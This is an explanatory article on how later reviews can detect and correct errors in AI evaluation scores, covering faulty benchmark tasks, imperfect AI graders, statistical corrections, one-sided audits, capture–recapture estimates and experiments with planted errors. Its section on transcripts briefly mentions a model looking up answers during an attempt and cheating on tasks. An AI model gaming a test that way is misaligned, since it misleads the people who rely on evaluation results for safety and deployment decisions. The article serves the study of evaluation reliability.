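# Whether later review can catch errors in AI evaluation results

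## How an AI evaluation produces a result, and where a later review comes in

An AI evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a series of tasks or questions, recording what it does, and summarizing that record as a number or a finding. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models take the same test. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

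OpenAI uses evaluation scores in deployment and safety decisions about its models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can mislead people about what models can do and so misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers use to justify releasing a system. A company may overlook a dangerous ability because a test wrongly failed the model, and customers may trust a model with work it cannot do after a wrong pass.

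The first run of an evaluation can contain mistakes, so it matters whether people can find and fix them afterwards. The original measurement is the first run and the score or finding it produced. A later review is any check after that, whether by the same team or by outsiders. It might be an audit of the tasks or a rerun, which repeats the evaluation on the same tasks.

### One task from start to published sentence

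*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An invented task illustrates each part.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 small programming tasks from public software projects. One task involves a program that a town library uses to calculate fines for overdue books, at 25 cents a day. The model is instructed to fix a bug that makes the program charge for days when the library is closed. The tests are short programs, hidden from the model, that run the repaired code on particular loans and compare the fine with an expected amount.

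In one test, a book is due on Friday and returned on Tuesday. The library is closed on Sundays, so the late days are Saturday, Monday and Tuesday, and the fine should be 75 cents. The test writer also counted Friday and set the expected fine at a dollar, and this wrong answer key makes every correct repair fail. Another test uses a return date earlier than the loan date and requires a particular error message that the instructions never mention. This is a missing requirement, one of four kinds of fault that OpenAI lists for coding tasks. The others are overly strict tests that enforce unstated details of how to write the code, tests that check too little, and instructions that mislead the model.

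A language model by itself only produces text. To open files and run code, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it through the task, and a computing environment, here a sealed-off virtual machine with a copy of the library's program inside. If the machine lacks software that the program needs, the model cannot test its own repair. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%, so a low score can reflect missing tools as much as the model's ability.

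Evaluators usually reach the model over the internet, through a company that runs it on its own servers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes providers that returned empty or cut-off responses even though the model had not reached its length limit. In the library task, a cut-off response might contain only half a file of code. The tests would then fail, and the model would score zero, just as it would if it could not do the task.

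If all goes well, the model reads the program, edits it, runs it a few times and submits the result. The transcript is the saved record of its messages, reasoning, actions and outputs. One possible error is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in the model's training data. For example, if the library's own programmers published a repair two years ago, the model may be writing it out from memory. A model can also look up an answer during the attempt, for instance in the project's saved history. A reviewer can find traces of a lookup in the transcript, but an answer recalled from memory may leave no trace.

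The grader then decides whether an attempt passes. It can be an answer key, a test program, a person or another model. Suppose the model's repair skips Sundays but forgets public holidays. If every test loan runs over an ordinary weekend, the repair still passes. This is a false pass, a wrong attempt scored as correct. The Friday test produces the opposite, a false fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions that cover these problems. A benchmark has task validity if a model can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader returns a pass if and only if the model has really done the task. The error message that nobody asked for breaks task validity, and the missing holiday test breaks outcome validity.

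The evaluators then average the task results. If the model passes 116 of the 200 tasks, it scores 58%. If the tasks are a random draw from all the jobs the benchmark represents, the standard error is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% range runs from roughly 51% to 65%. Many published comparisons leave out such ranges. The Oxford Internet Institute and its partners reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies behind them used statistical methods when comparing models.

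Averaging is also where selective reporting enters. If a server fault cut short ten of the 84 failed attempts, the score is 58% when those ten count as failures and 61% (116 of 190) when they are left out. Either rule is defensible, but only if the evaluators choose it before seeing the scores and report both the rule and the ten interrupted attempts. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

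In the last step, someone puts the result into words. "The model passed 58% of 200 programming tasks" is a modest claim, but "The model cannot yet do a junior programmer's job" overstates the result, because the job includes much that the tasks didn't test. It is just as easy to overstate a result in the model's favor, such as by describing a good score on multiple-choice medical questions as doctor-level expertise.

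It is less clear how these errors combine. Caban (2026) proposes in *Measurement Without Validity* that they multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal when its makers generate the tasks, 80% when it simulates the world and 75% when it judges the result, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, overall. Caban offers the formula as a rule of thumb and does not claim to have proved it. In an average, though, errors can cancel. Eight false passes and eight false fails would leave the 58% average unchanged even though sixteen tasks were scored wrongly, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the individual tasks were scored correctly.

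### What the reviewer has in hand

The most useful way to sort later reviews is by the material the reviewer can obtain, though they also differ in method, cost and independence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a 2026 paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, sorts investigations this way because the same party may have different access in different incidents. The table applies that idea to evaluations.

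| What the reviewer has | Errors within reach in principle | Errors that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The report only | Overstated conclusions, figures that do not add up, missing margins of error | Faults in tasks, grading or attempts that leave the published figures plausible |
| The scores per task | Wrong averages, missing tasks, tasks with an odd pattern of results | The reason a task looks odd |
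| The tasks and the grader | Wrong answer keys, missing requirements, tests that would let a bad repair through | Truncated output; whether a faulty test changed a particular result |
| The transcripts | Truncated output, broken tools, answers the model looked up; with the tasks and grader, actual false passes and false fails | Answers the model remembered from training; runs that nobody saved |
| The model itself | Luck in a single run, faulty access, signs of contamination | Faults in the tasks and grader, if the rerun uses them unchanged |

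In a document-only review, the reviewer has only the report. For the 58% score, the reviewer can ask how many tasks there were, what happened to unfinished attempts and whether the conclusion follows, but can't see the wrong fine in the Friday test. Liu found four errors in the grading, cost accounting and record-keeping of two public leaderboards, none of which could be detected from the score alone. *Compared to What?*, a 2026 benchmark paper on the security of AI-written code, describes an error that an outside researcher caught because the team had released its prompts, raw outputs and analysis code. If only the summary tables had been public, the error would have stayed indefinitely, because nothing in the tables was wrong.

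Per-task scores can help a reviewer find faulty tasks, provided that many models have taken the same test. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume, as anyone who reports an average already does, that the average sums up a model's ability. It follows mathematically that a model's chance of passing a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and that models with high totals should pass any given task more often than models with low totals. A task that strong models fail and weak ones pass is therefore suspect. The Friday test might well show this pattern if weaker models tend to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. However, a benchmark that measures several different skills can produce odd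 patterns even when no task is faulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, calls for evaluators to publish each task's content and the model's response alongside its score, which would let a reader trace a pattern to its source.

A reviewer who can see the tasks and the grader can work out the fine by hand and find the mistake at once. Transcripts show what happened in each attempt. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may point to a shortcut, and at failures that ran into a length limit. To decide whether an attempt involved cheating, the reviewer needs the instructions as well as the transcript, to know what the rules were.

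With access to the model, a reviewer can rerun the evaluation and also change the task to see what happens, which a transcript doesn't allow. If the model repairs the library's program but struggles with the same bug in an unfamiliar program for car parks, the reviewer has reason to suspect contamination. Proving it would require examining the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 study of third-party assessment, classes access to training data, internal logs and documentation as "outside-the-box" access and reports that outsiders seldom get it.

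A reviewer can have what one row of the table describes without having what the others describe. Anyone with an account can query a public model without seeing the transcripts behind its published score, and a company's own staff may be missing transcripts that they forgot to save. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, tells evaluators to keep full records of the model's attempts and of any AI grader's verdicts, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. It warns that without those details, nobody may be able to interpret the records later. The original team's record-keeping therefore determines much of what a later review can achieve.

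### From noticing an error to changing a decision

People often say that a review "caught" an error. The word covers four separate achievements, and a review can manage one without the next.

Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and the odd pattern of results on the library task would be enough to show that. Diagnosis means finding the cause, which in this case was that the test's author counted the due date as a late day. The same pattern could have come from a missing requirement or from chance, and each cause needs a different remedy.

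Correction means replacing the number with a better one. For the library task this is easy if the evaluators saved every submitted repair, because they can fix the test, run it on the old submissions and count again. If they threw the submissions away, they need a rerun, which yields a new measurement with its own random variation and possible faults. A correction must cover passes as well as failures. Suppose the 200 results include nine false fails and six false passes. The right total is then 116 + 9 − 6 = 119, or 59.5%. Reviewers who re-examine only the failures, a one-sided audit, would get 125, or 62.5%, which is further from the right total than the original 116.

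Errors are often detected and diagnosed but not corrected. The maintainers of one of Liu's two leaderboards confirmed three errors within five weeks and posted notes about them, but the published numbers did not change.

Fourth, a review can change a decision. Suppose the company's safety rules require tighter security for any model that passes 60% of these tasks. The original 58% and the corrected 59.5% are both below that threshold, so a successful correction doesn't change the decision, while the one-sided audit would have triggered the extra security by mistake. With a margin of error of seven points, though, a cautious company might tighten security at any of these scores. A decision can also change before anyone has corrected a score, as when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a coding benchmark after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review can also come too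 late to change a decision. If the company releases the model in March and the reviewers finish in June, the corrected score may still inform the next release, but the model will already have been in use for three months.

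## What theory says a review can and cannot recover

In a larger invented example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks, and 700 are correct. The grader, a second AI model, passes 80% of the correct attempts (560) and 10% of the wrong ones (30). The company therefore reports a score of 59%, although the true score is 70%. The 1,000 verdicts include 140 false fails and 30 false passes.

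Sensitivity is the share of correct attempts that a grader passes, here 80%. Specificity is the share of wrong attempts that it fails, here 90%. What a reviewer can recover depends largely on how much they know about those two rates.

### Information that the record has lost

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets the outer limit. Let X be the model's behaviour, Y the record of it, and Z whatever a reviewer works out from the record alone. Then

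I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, no analysis of a record can hold more information about the behaviour than the record does. It makes no difference how clever the analysis is, or whether a person or a future AI model carries it out.

This is because two different behaviours can leave the same record, and any method applied to that record then gives the same answer for both. For example, a score of 59.0% fits both 700 correct attempts with the grader described above and 550 correct attempts with a grader that passes 95% of correct work and 15% of wrong work.

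An evaluation discards information in stages, however, so a reviewer can sometimes recover it by going back to an earlier stage. If the company saved the submitted code, regrading it could expose all 170 errors, because the code contains information that the verdicts leave out.

Without the code, a reviewer can learn more only from information outside the record, such as a new run of the model or knowledge of how the errors arise. For example, a reviewer who knows from other work that the grader marks a fifth of correct attempts as wrong can use this to reinterpret the score.

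### Correcting a total

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago, because they often estimate how common a disease is by counting positive tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. Let p be the reported score and t the true one. Passes come from correct attempts that the grader passes and from wrong attempts that it also passes, so

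p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.59 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70, the true 70%.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. About a third of the 410 recorded failures were actually correct, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. A company therefore can't use the corrected average to determine whether its model can do one particular dangerous task.

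The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how much better than chance the grader is. When a grader passes wrong attempts at the same rate as correct ones, J is zero and the formula is undefined. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that no other formula could do better in this case, because the reported rate would be the same whatever the true rate was.

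In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to AI models used as graders. They show that the direction of the bias depends on the model under test. For the grader in the example, the two kinds of error cancel when exactly a third of attempts are correct. Its scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. It also shrinks the differences between models, so true scores of 70% and 40% would become 59% and 38%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 21.

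In simulations with 1,000 graded attempts and 200 expert labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% range around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at the few accuracies where the errors cancelled out. The range around the corrected score contained the true value about 95% of the time.

### Where the error rates come from

In practice a reviewer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, usually by having experts label a sample of attempts and comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts. Estimating them adds uncertainty. Suppose experts label 200 further attempts by the same model and find 140 correct and 60 wrong, and the AI grader makes its usual errors on them. The corrected score is still 70%, but its 95% margin is now almost nine points either way. The raw score's margin is only three points, which is misleading because the score is 11 points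 off.

The reviewer could also ignore the AI grader and report that 140 of the 200 labelled attempts were correct. This also gives 70%, with a margin of about six points, so in this case a plain average of the experts' labels is more precise than the corrected score. By a formula that Lee and colleagues derive, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must judge at least about 85% of attempts correctly before the corrected score can be more precise. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

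Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that combines both sources. It starts from the experts' average and adjusts it for any difference between the grader's pass rate on the full test and on the labelled sample. The worse the grader, the less weight the adjustment gets. In the example, this reduces the margin to about five points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found such methods more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass-or-fail grading.

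The older correction is still useful because its labels can come from attempts outside the test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if the share of correct work differs between the labelled attempts and the test, whereas the basic prediction-powered estimate becomes biased. The older correction requires only that the grader's two error rates be the same in both sets. If they are, a company that tests a new model every month could label one set of attempts and reuse it each time.

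The result depends on whether the error rates carry over, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where they did not. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of an AI grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma fell 33 points behind, with a 95% range that excluded zero by a wide margin. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (J was 0.09) and considerably better on Qwen's (0.38), and the formula magnifies this mismatch by dividing it by J. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave a range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A prediction-powered estimate with separate labels correctly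 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

Fiedler chose biology as a bad case, and the shared correction worked better on the mathematics questions in the same study. Even there, it produced a 9-point difference between two models that were almost level.

Other evidence suggests that a grader's error rates vary with the model it is grading. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI graders on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of Olympiad-level mathematics. One was Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own grader, and the other was GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Mathematicians checked 100 of the graders' disagreements over GPT-5's answers. After excluding faulty problems and answer keys, they found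 Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements. A reviewer comparing models therefore needs labels for each one until there is evidence that the error rates match, and this requirement removes much of the promised saving.

The number of labels of each kind also matters. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

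*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a similar problem when it measured how often AI recommenders suggest items missing from a catalog. For films, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study kept its raw rates as the main result. With more labels, the method can be applied to many unlabelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct an AI classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the classifier's error rates were constant across all of them.

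A corrected score thus depends on assumptions that a raw score does not show. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) argues that evaluators should disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. It also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The margins above are for the wider pool.

### Auditing only the failures

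The 410 failures are a natural place to look for mistakes, because a developer has good reason to complain about a false fail and little reason to report a false pass. Suppose experts regrade all 410 without error. They find the 140 false fails, and the score rises to 730 out of 1,000, or 73%. This is higher than the true score of 70%, because the 30 false passes are still counted. Some real benchmark audits also recheck only the failures.

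The audit still helped here, since the score is now 3 points off instead of 11, but in the library example a one-sided audit made the score worse. Before an audit of failures, the score is off by the difference between false fails and false passes, and afterwards it is off by the false passes alone. The audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if false fails are more than twice as common as false passes, and a reviewer who hasn't looked at any passes doesn't know whether they are.

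Auditing only the failures also distorts comparisons between models. For example, a weaker model might make 400 correct attempts and 600 wrong ones, and the grader might pass 320 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. The audit then raises the model's score from 38% to 46%, which is 6 points above the true 40%. This overshoot is twice that of the stronger model because the weaker model makes more wrong attempts for the grader to pass.

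Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

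Begg and Greenes published a remedy in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests* describes the method as using the proportions among the checked cases to calculate the expected numbers among the unchecked ones. Suppose the experts grade all 410 failures and a random tenth of the passes, 59 attempts, of which 3 turn out to be wrong. If they calculate the grader's sensitivity from the checked attempts alone, they get 56 passes out of 196 correct attempts, or 29%, which is too low because they checked so few passes. If they first multiply the results for the passes by ten, they get 560 true and 30 false passes, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Adding the 140 correct attempts that the grader failed and subtracting the 30 false passes gives a corrected total of 590 + 140 − 30 = 700.

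The 59 extra checks have removed the bias, but the corrected score still depends on chance. A different random tenth could easily have held one false pass or five, which would have put the corrected score at 72% or 68%. There is a 4% chance that it would have held none, which would have left the score at 73% and the experts more confident in it than before. The title of a simulation study on the method describes the general problem: *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*. When errors in the lightly checked group are rarer, the sample from it has to be larger.

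### What a single number leaves open

A reviewer who has only the published 59.0% and no labels can still work out which true success rates are consistent with it. If the reviewer knows nothing about the grader, any rate from 0% to 100% is possible. All 1,000 attempts could be correct if the grader's sensitivity were 59%, or all could be wrong if it passed 59% of wrong work.

Some knowledge of similar graders narrows the range of possible true scores. Suppose the reviewer is confident that sensitivity lies between 0.70 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.85 and 0.99. The highest sensitivity and lowest specificity give the lowest true score, (0.59 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.80, or 55%. The lowest sensitivity and highest specificity give the highest, 0.58 / 0.69, or 84%. Every value in between is possible, and more attempts would not shrink the range, because it does not come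 from sampling error. Checking whether the report's figures agree with one another may expose an arithmetic error, but consistent figures are compatible with every score in this range.

Learning the grader's sensitivity helps more than learning its specificity. Knowing that specificity is exactly 0.90 still leaves a range of 58% to 82%, while knowing that sensitivity is exactly 0.80 narrows it to between 68% and 73%. Most of the attempts are correct, so most of the uncertainty is about how often the grader passes correct work. Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for dividing expert labels between correct and wrong attempts, which suggests a ratio of roughly two to one for the grader in the example.

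The formula can also rule out mistaken beliefs about the grader. Edwards and colleagues note that some pairs of error rates could not have produced the observed result under any true rate. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 50% and J above zero could not have passed 59% of a large set of attempts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the error rates into the estimate, which makes use of partial knowledge of a grader without treating that knowledge as exact.

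Review is least informative when a poor detector reports nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that looks for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge like that flags one case in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, though the paper offers this calculation only as an illustration. If it flags none, that result sets no upper limit on the true rate, because a judge that cannot recognize a defect will report zero however common the defect is. This matters for safety tests, where "we found no dangerous behaviour" is often the result a company most wants to publish.

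### Several reviews in a row

A company can commission a second review to catch errors the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of errors, independently of the others. Two reviewers would together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Of the 170 grading errors in the example, about 15 would survive two reviews and about 5 would survive three.

Now suppose that all reviewers share a blind spot covering a fifth of the errors, 34 of the 170, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous and everyone reads them as the test writer did. Each reviewer still catches 70% of all errors, which means seven-eighths of the 136 outside the blind spot. The first reviewer leaves 51 errors, the 34 in the blind spot and 17 others. The second finds about 15 of the 17, so 36 errors survive, or 21% of the total. A third would remove the last two or so outside the blind spot, but no number of further reviews would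 bring the share of missed errors below 20%. If the 34 are all false fails, the corrected score settles at 66.6%, and the reviewers' agreement makes that score look confirmed even though it is wrong.

The second reviewer in this case catches 70% of all errors but only 29% of those the first reviewer missed. A reviewer's catch rate on unreviewed work is therefore a poor guide to how much the same person will add after someone else has reviewed it.

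Ballon and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind in practice. Some Omni-MATH problems referred to a missing picture. In one case, GPT-5 replied that it could not find the perimeter of a figure without seeing the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the reply wrong because it did not match the answer key. GPT-5 mini, the stronger grader, also failed to flag such problems. Both graders judged replies against the answer key, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the fault. A mathematician found these problems by reading the questions.

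Financial auditors have a formula for layers of checking, called the audit risk model. It multiplies three probabilities: inherent risk, that an account contains a serious misstatement; control risk, that the company's own controls fail to catch it; and detection risk, that the auditor misses it too. A version from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, quoted in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, has four terms. *Auditing Standard No. 8*, from PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of public companies, treats inherent and control risk as properties of the company, which the auditor can assess but not change. The auditor controls only detection risk. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the current version of the standard, the auditor needs a lower detection risk, and so more evidence, when the risk of misstatement is higher.

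For AI evaluation, the model suggests focusing review where errors are likely and the original team's checks are weak. Suppose half of all evaluations contain a serious error, the team's own checks miss 30% of these errors, and an outside reviewer misses 30% of those that remain. Then 4.5% of evaluations (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) would have a serious error that nobody catches.

That product is only right if the layers fail independently, and accountants have long criticized the model for assuming that they do. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that many researchers and practitioners think the components depend on one another, which can bias the estimate of risk. With the shared blind spot described above, the 4.5% figure becomes 10.6%. If an outside reviewer uses the same answer key, AI grader or idea of what counts as success as the original team, the figure is likely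 to be nearer 10.6%.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two reviewers can compare their lists of errors to estimate how many they both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faulty tasks in a benchmark, another finds 30, and 20 tasks are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faulty tasks, there are 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20). The two lists together contain 50 different tasks, so about 10 remain unfound.

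This estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If some errors are obvious, both reviewers tend to find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Shared blind spots are the extreme case, because the estimate leaves out any error that neither reviewer can recognize. If the benchmark had another 15 faulty tasks of this kind, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 10 unfound errors when the real number was 25.

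Contact between reviewers also inflates the overlap. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed human labellers the AI judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it. If reviewers specialize, the error can go the other way. One who checks only answer keys and one who checks only instructions will find few of the same errors, so the formula will overestimate the total.

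Software engineers have tested the method on real documents. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. The most thorough test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). It used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which six to eight software professionals from a NASA centre had each inspected separately. The study grouped these inspectors into every possible team of a given size. Most estimates were too low, and no method was accurate enough to be useful with two or three inspectors. With three, one of the better methods, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low. That method did much better with four or more, although individual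 estimates still varied widely. Most AI evaluations get two independent reviews at best, so an estimate of 10 unfound errors should be read as "probably at least 10".

Attempts to adjust for the bias have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people search a text for language errors, and the basic method underestimated the number of errors. They then grouped the errors by how many readers had found each one and made a separate estimate for each group. One grouping reduced the underestimate, and another produced an overestimate.

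A related approach estimates how often users will run into an undiscovered defect, rather than how many such defects remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses an estimate that is never too low on average. In one simulated case it gave 29.3% when the true figure was 27.7%. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when deciding whether to release a model. But the simulation counts every encounter with a defect as a discovery, and a false pass can go unnoticed even when someone encounters it.

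Someone can also plant a known number of errors before a review to estimate how many real ones there are. If they add 20 faulty tasks to a benchmark, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 45 real faults, the reviewer's catch rate is 75% and the estimated number of real faults is 60. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software testing to work by Mills in 1972. They also report the main objection, that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones. This makes the catch rate look too high and the estimate of remaining faults again too low.

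## Experiments that test reviewers against known errors

Researchers can also test reviewers by planting errors in the work they review. Medical journals have run several such experiments on their peer reviewers, the outside experts who check a manuscript before publication.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Some reviewers received the paper without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports, but neither measure significantly affected how many weaknesses they found. One group thought the paper was an ordinary submission, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low average.

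The BMJ, a British medical journal, later tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials and sent the reports, one at a time, to about 600 reviewers. After the first report, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. In the second report, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96, and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, the trained groups' advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

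In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers across all three groups found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors in each paper. The small rise may be misleading, because the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

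Reviewers also differed in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failings in academic publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had noticed each error independently, the standard deviation could not have exceeded √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4, however much the errors varied in difficulty. The wider spread suggests that some reviewers were more skilled or more thorough than others. In a study by Callaham and colleagues that used a fictitious manuscript, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those they rated poorly. Choosing good reviewers may therefore improve error detection more than a day of training does.

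The averages may understate how many errors reviewers can find. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. Three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper, but someone correcting an evaluation score needs to find every error, because each one can change the total.

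Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

### AI auditors and lists of known faults

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that uses a language model to look for contradictions among a benchmark task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and computing environment.

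The model works through the steps of one long prompt in order. It first identifies what output the instructions require. It then checks whether the reference solution uses the right method, whether the scoring code tests what the instructions require, whether the instructions leave out or contradict anything, and whether the environment contains the necessary files and software. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding includes evidence and a confidence rating, and BenchGuard discards those rated below 0.3. Human experts decide which of the remaining findings are real.

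Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the reference solution read a different data file from the one named in the instructions. In another, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the scoring code checked for ordinary names such as Foscarnet, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

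Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects, and four other models found seven each. Together, the five models found 11. When they could also read programs that AI agents had written for the tasks, they found all 12 together.

These figures cover only the 12 defects that Tu and colleagues found through their own auditing and then confirmed, so they aren't catch rates for all the defects in ScienceAgentBench. If the benchmark had 30 more defects that no language model could recognize, the results would be exactly the same. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the 12 "a confirmed-discovery set, not an independent recall oracle". The figures do show that a single model often misses defects that the wider audit found.

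BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best model identified 13 of them (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%), for under $15 in total. Tu and colleagues say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard, although the revised tasks came from Phylo, a company where four of the six authors work.

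Using five models together helped less than their separate results would suggest. If the models had missed issues independently, all five would have missed about one of the 24 issues, but they missed four. For three of those four, at least one model pointed to the right area without identifying the cause. Tu and colleagues attribute most of these near misses to conventions of the scientific field, which a model can't discover by comparing one file with another.

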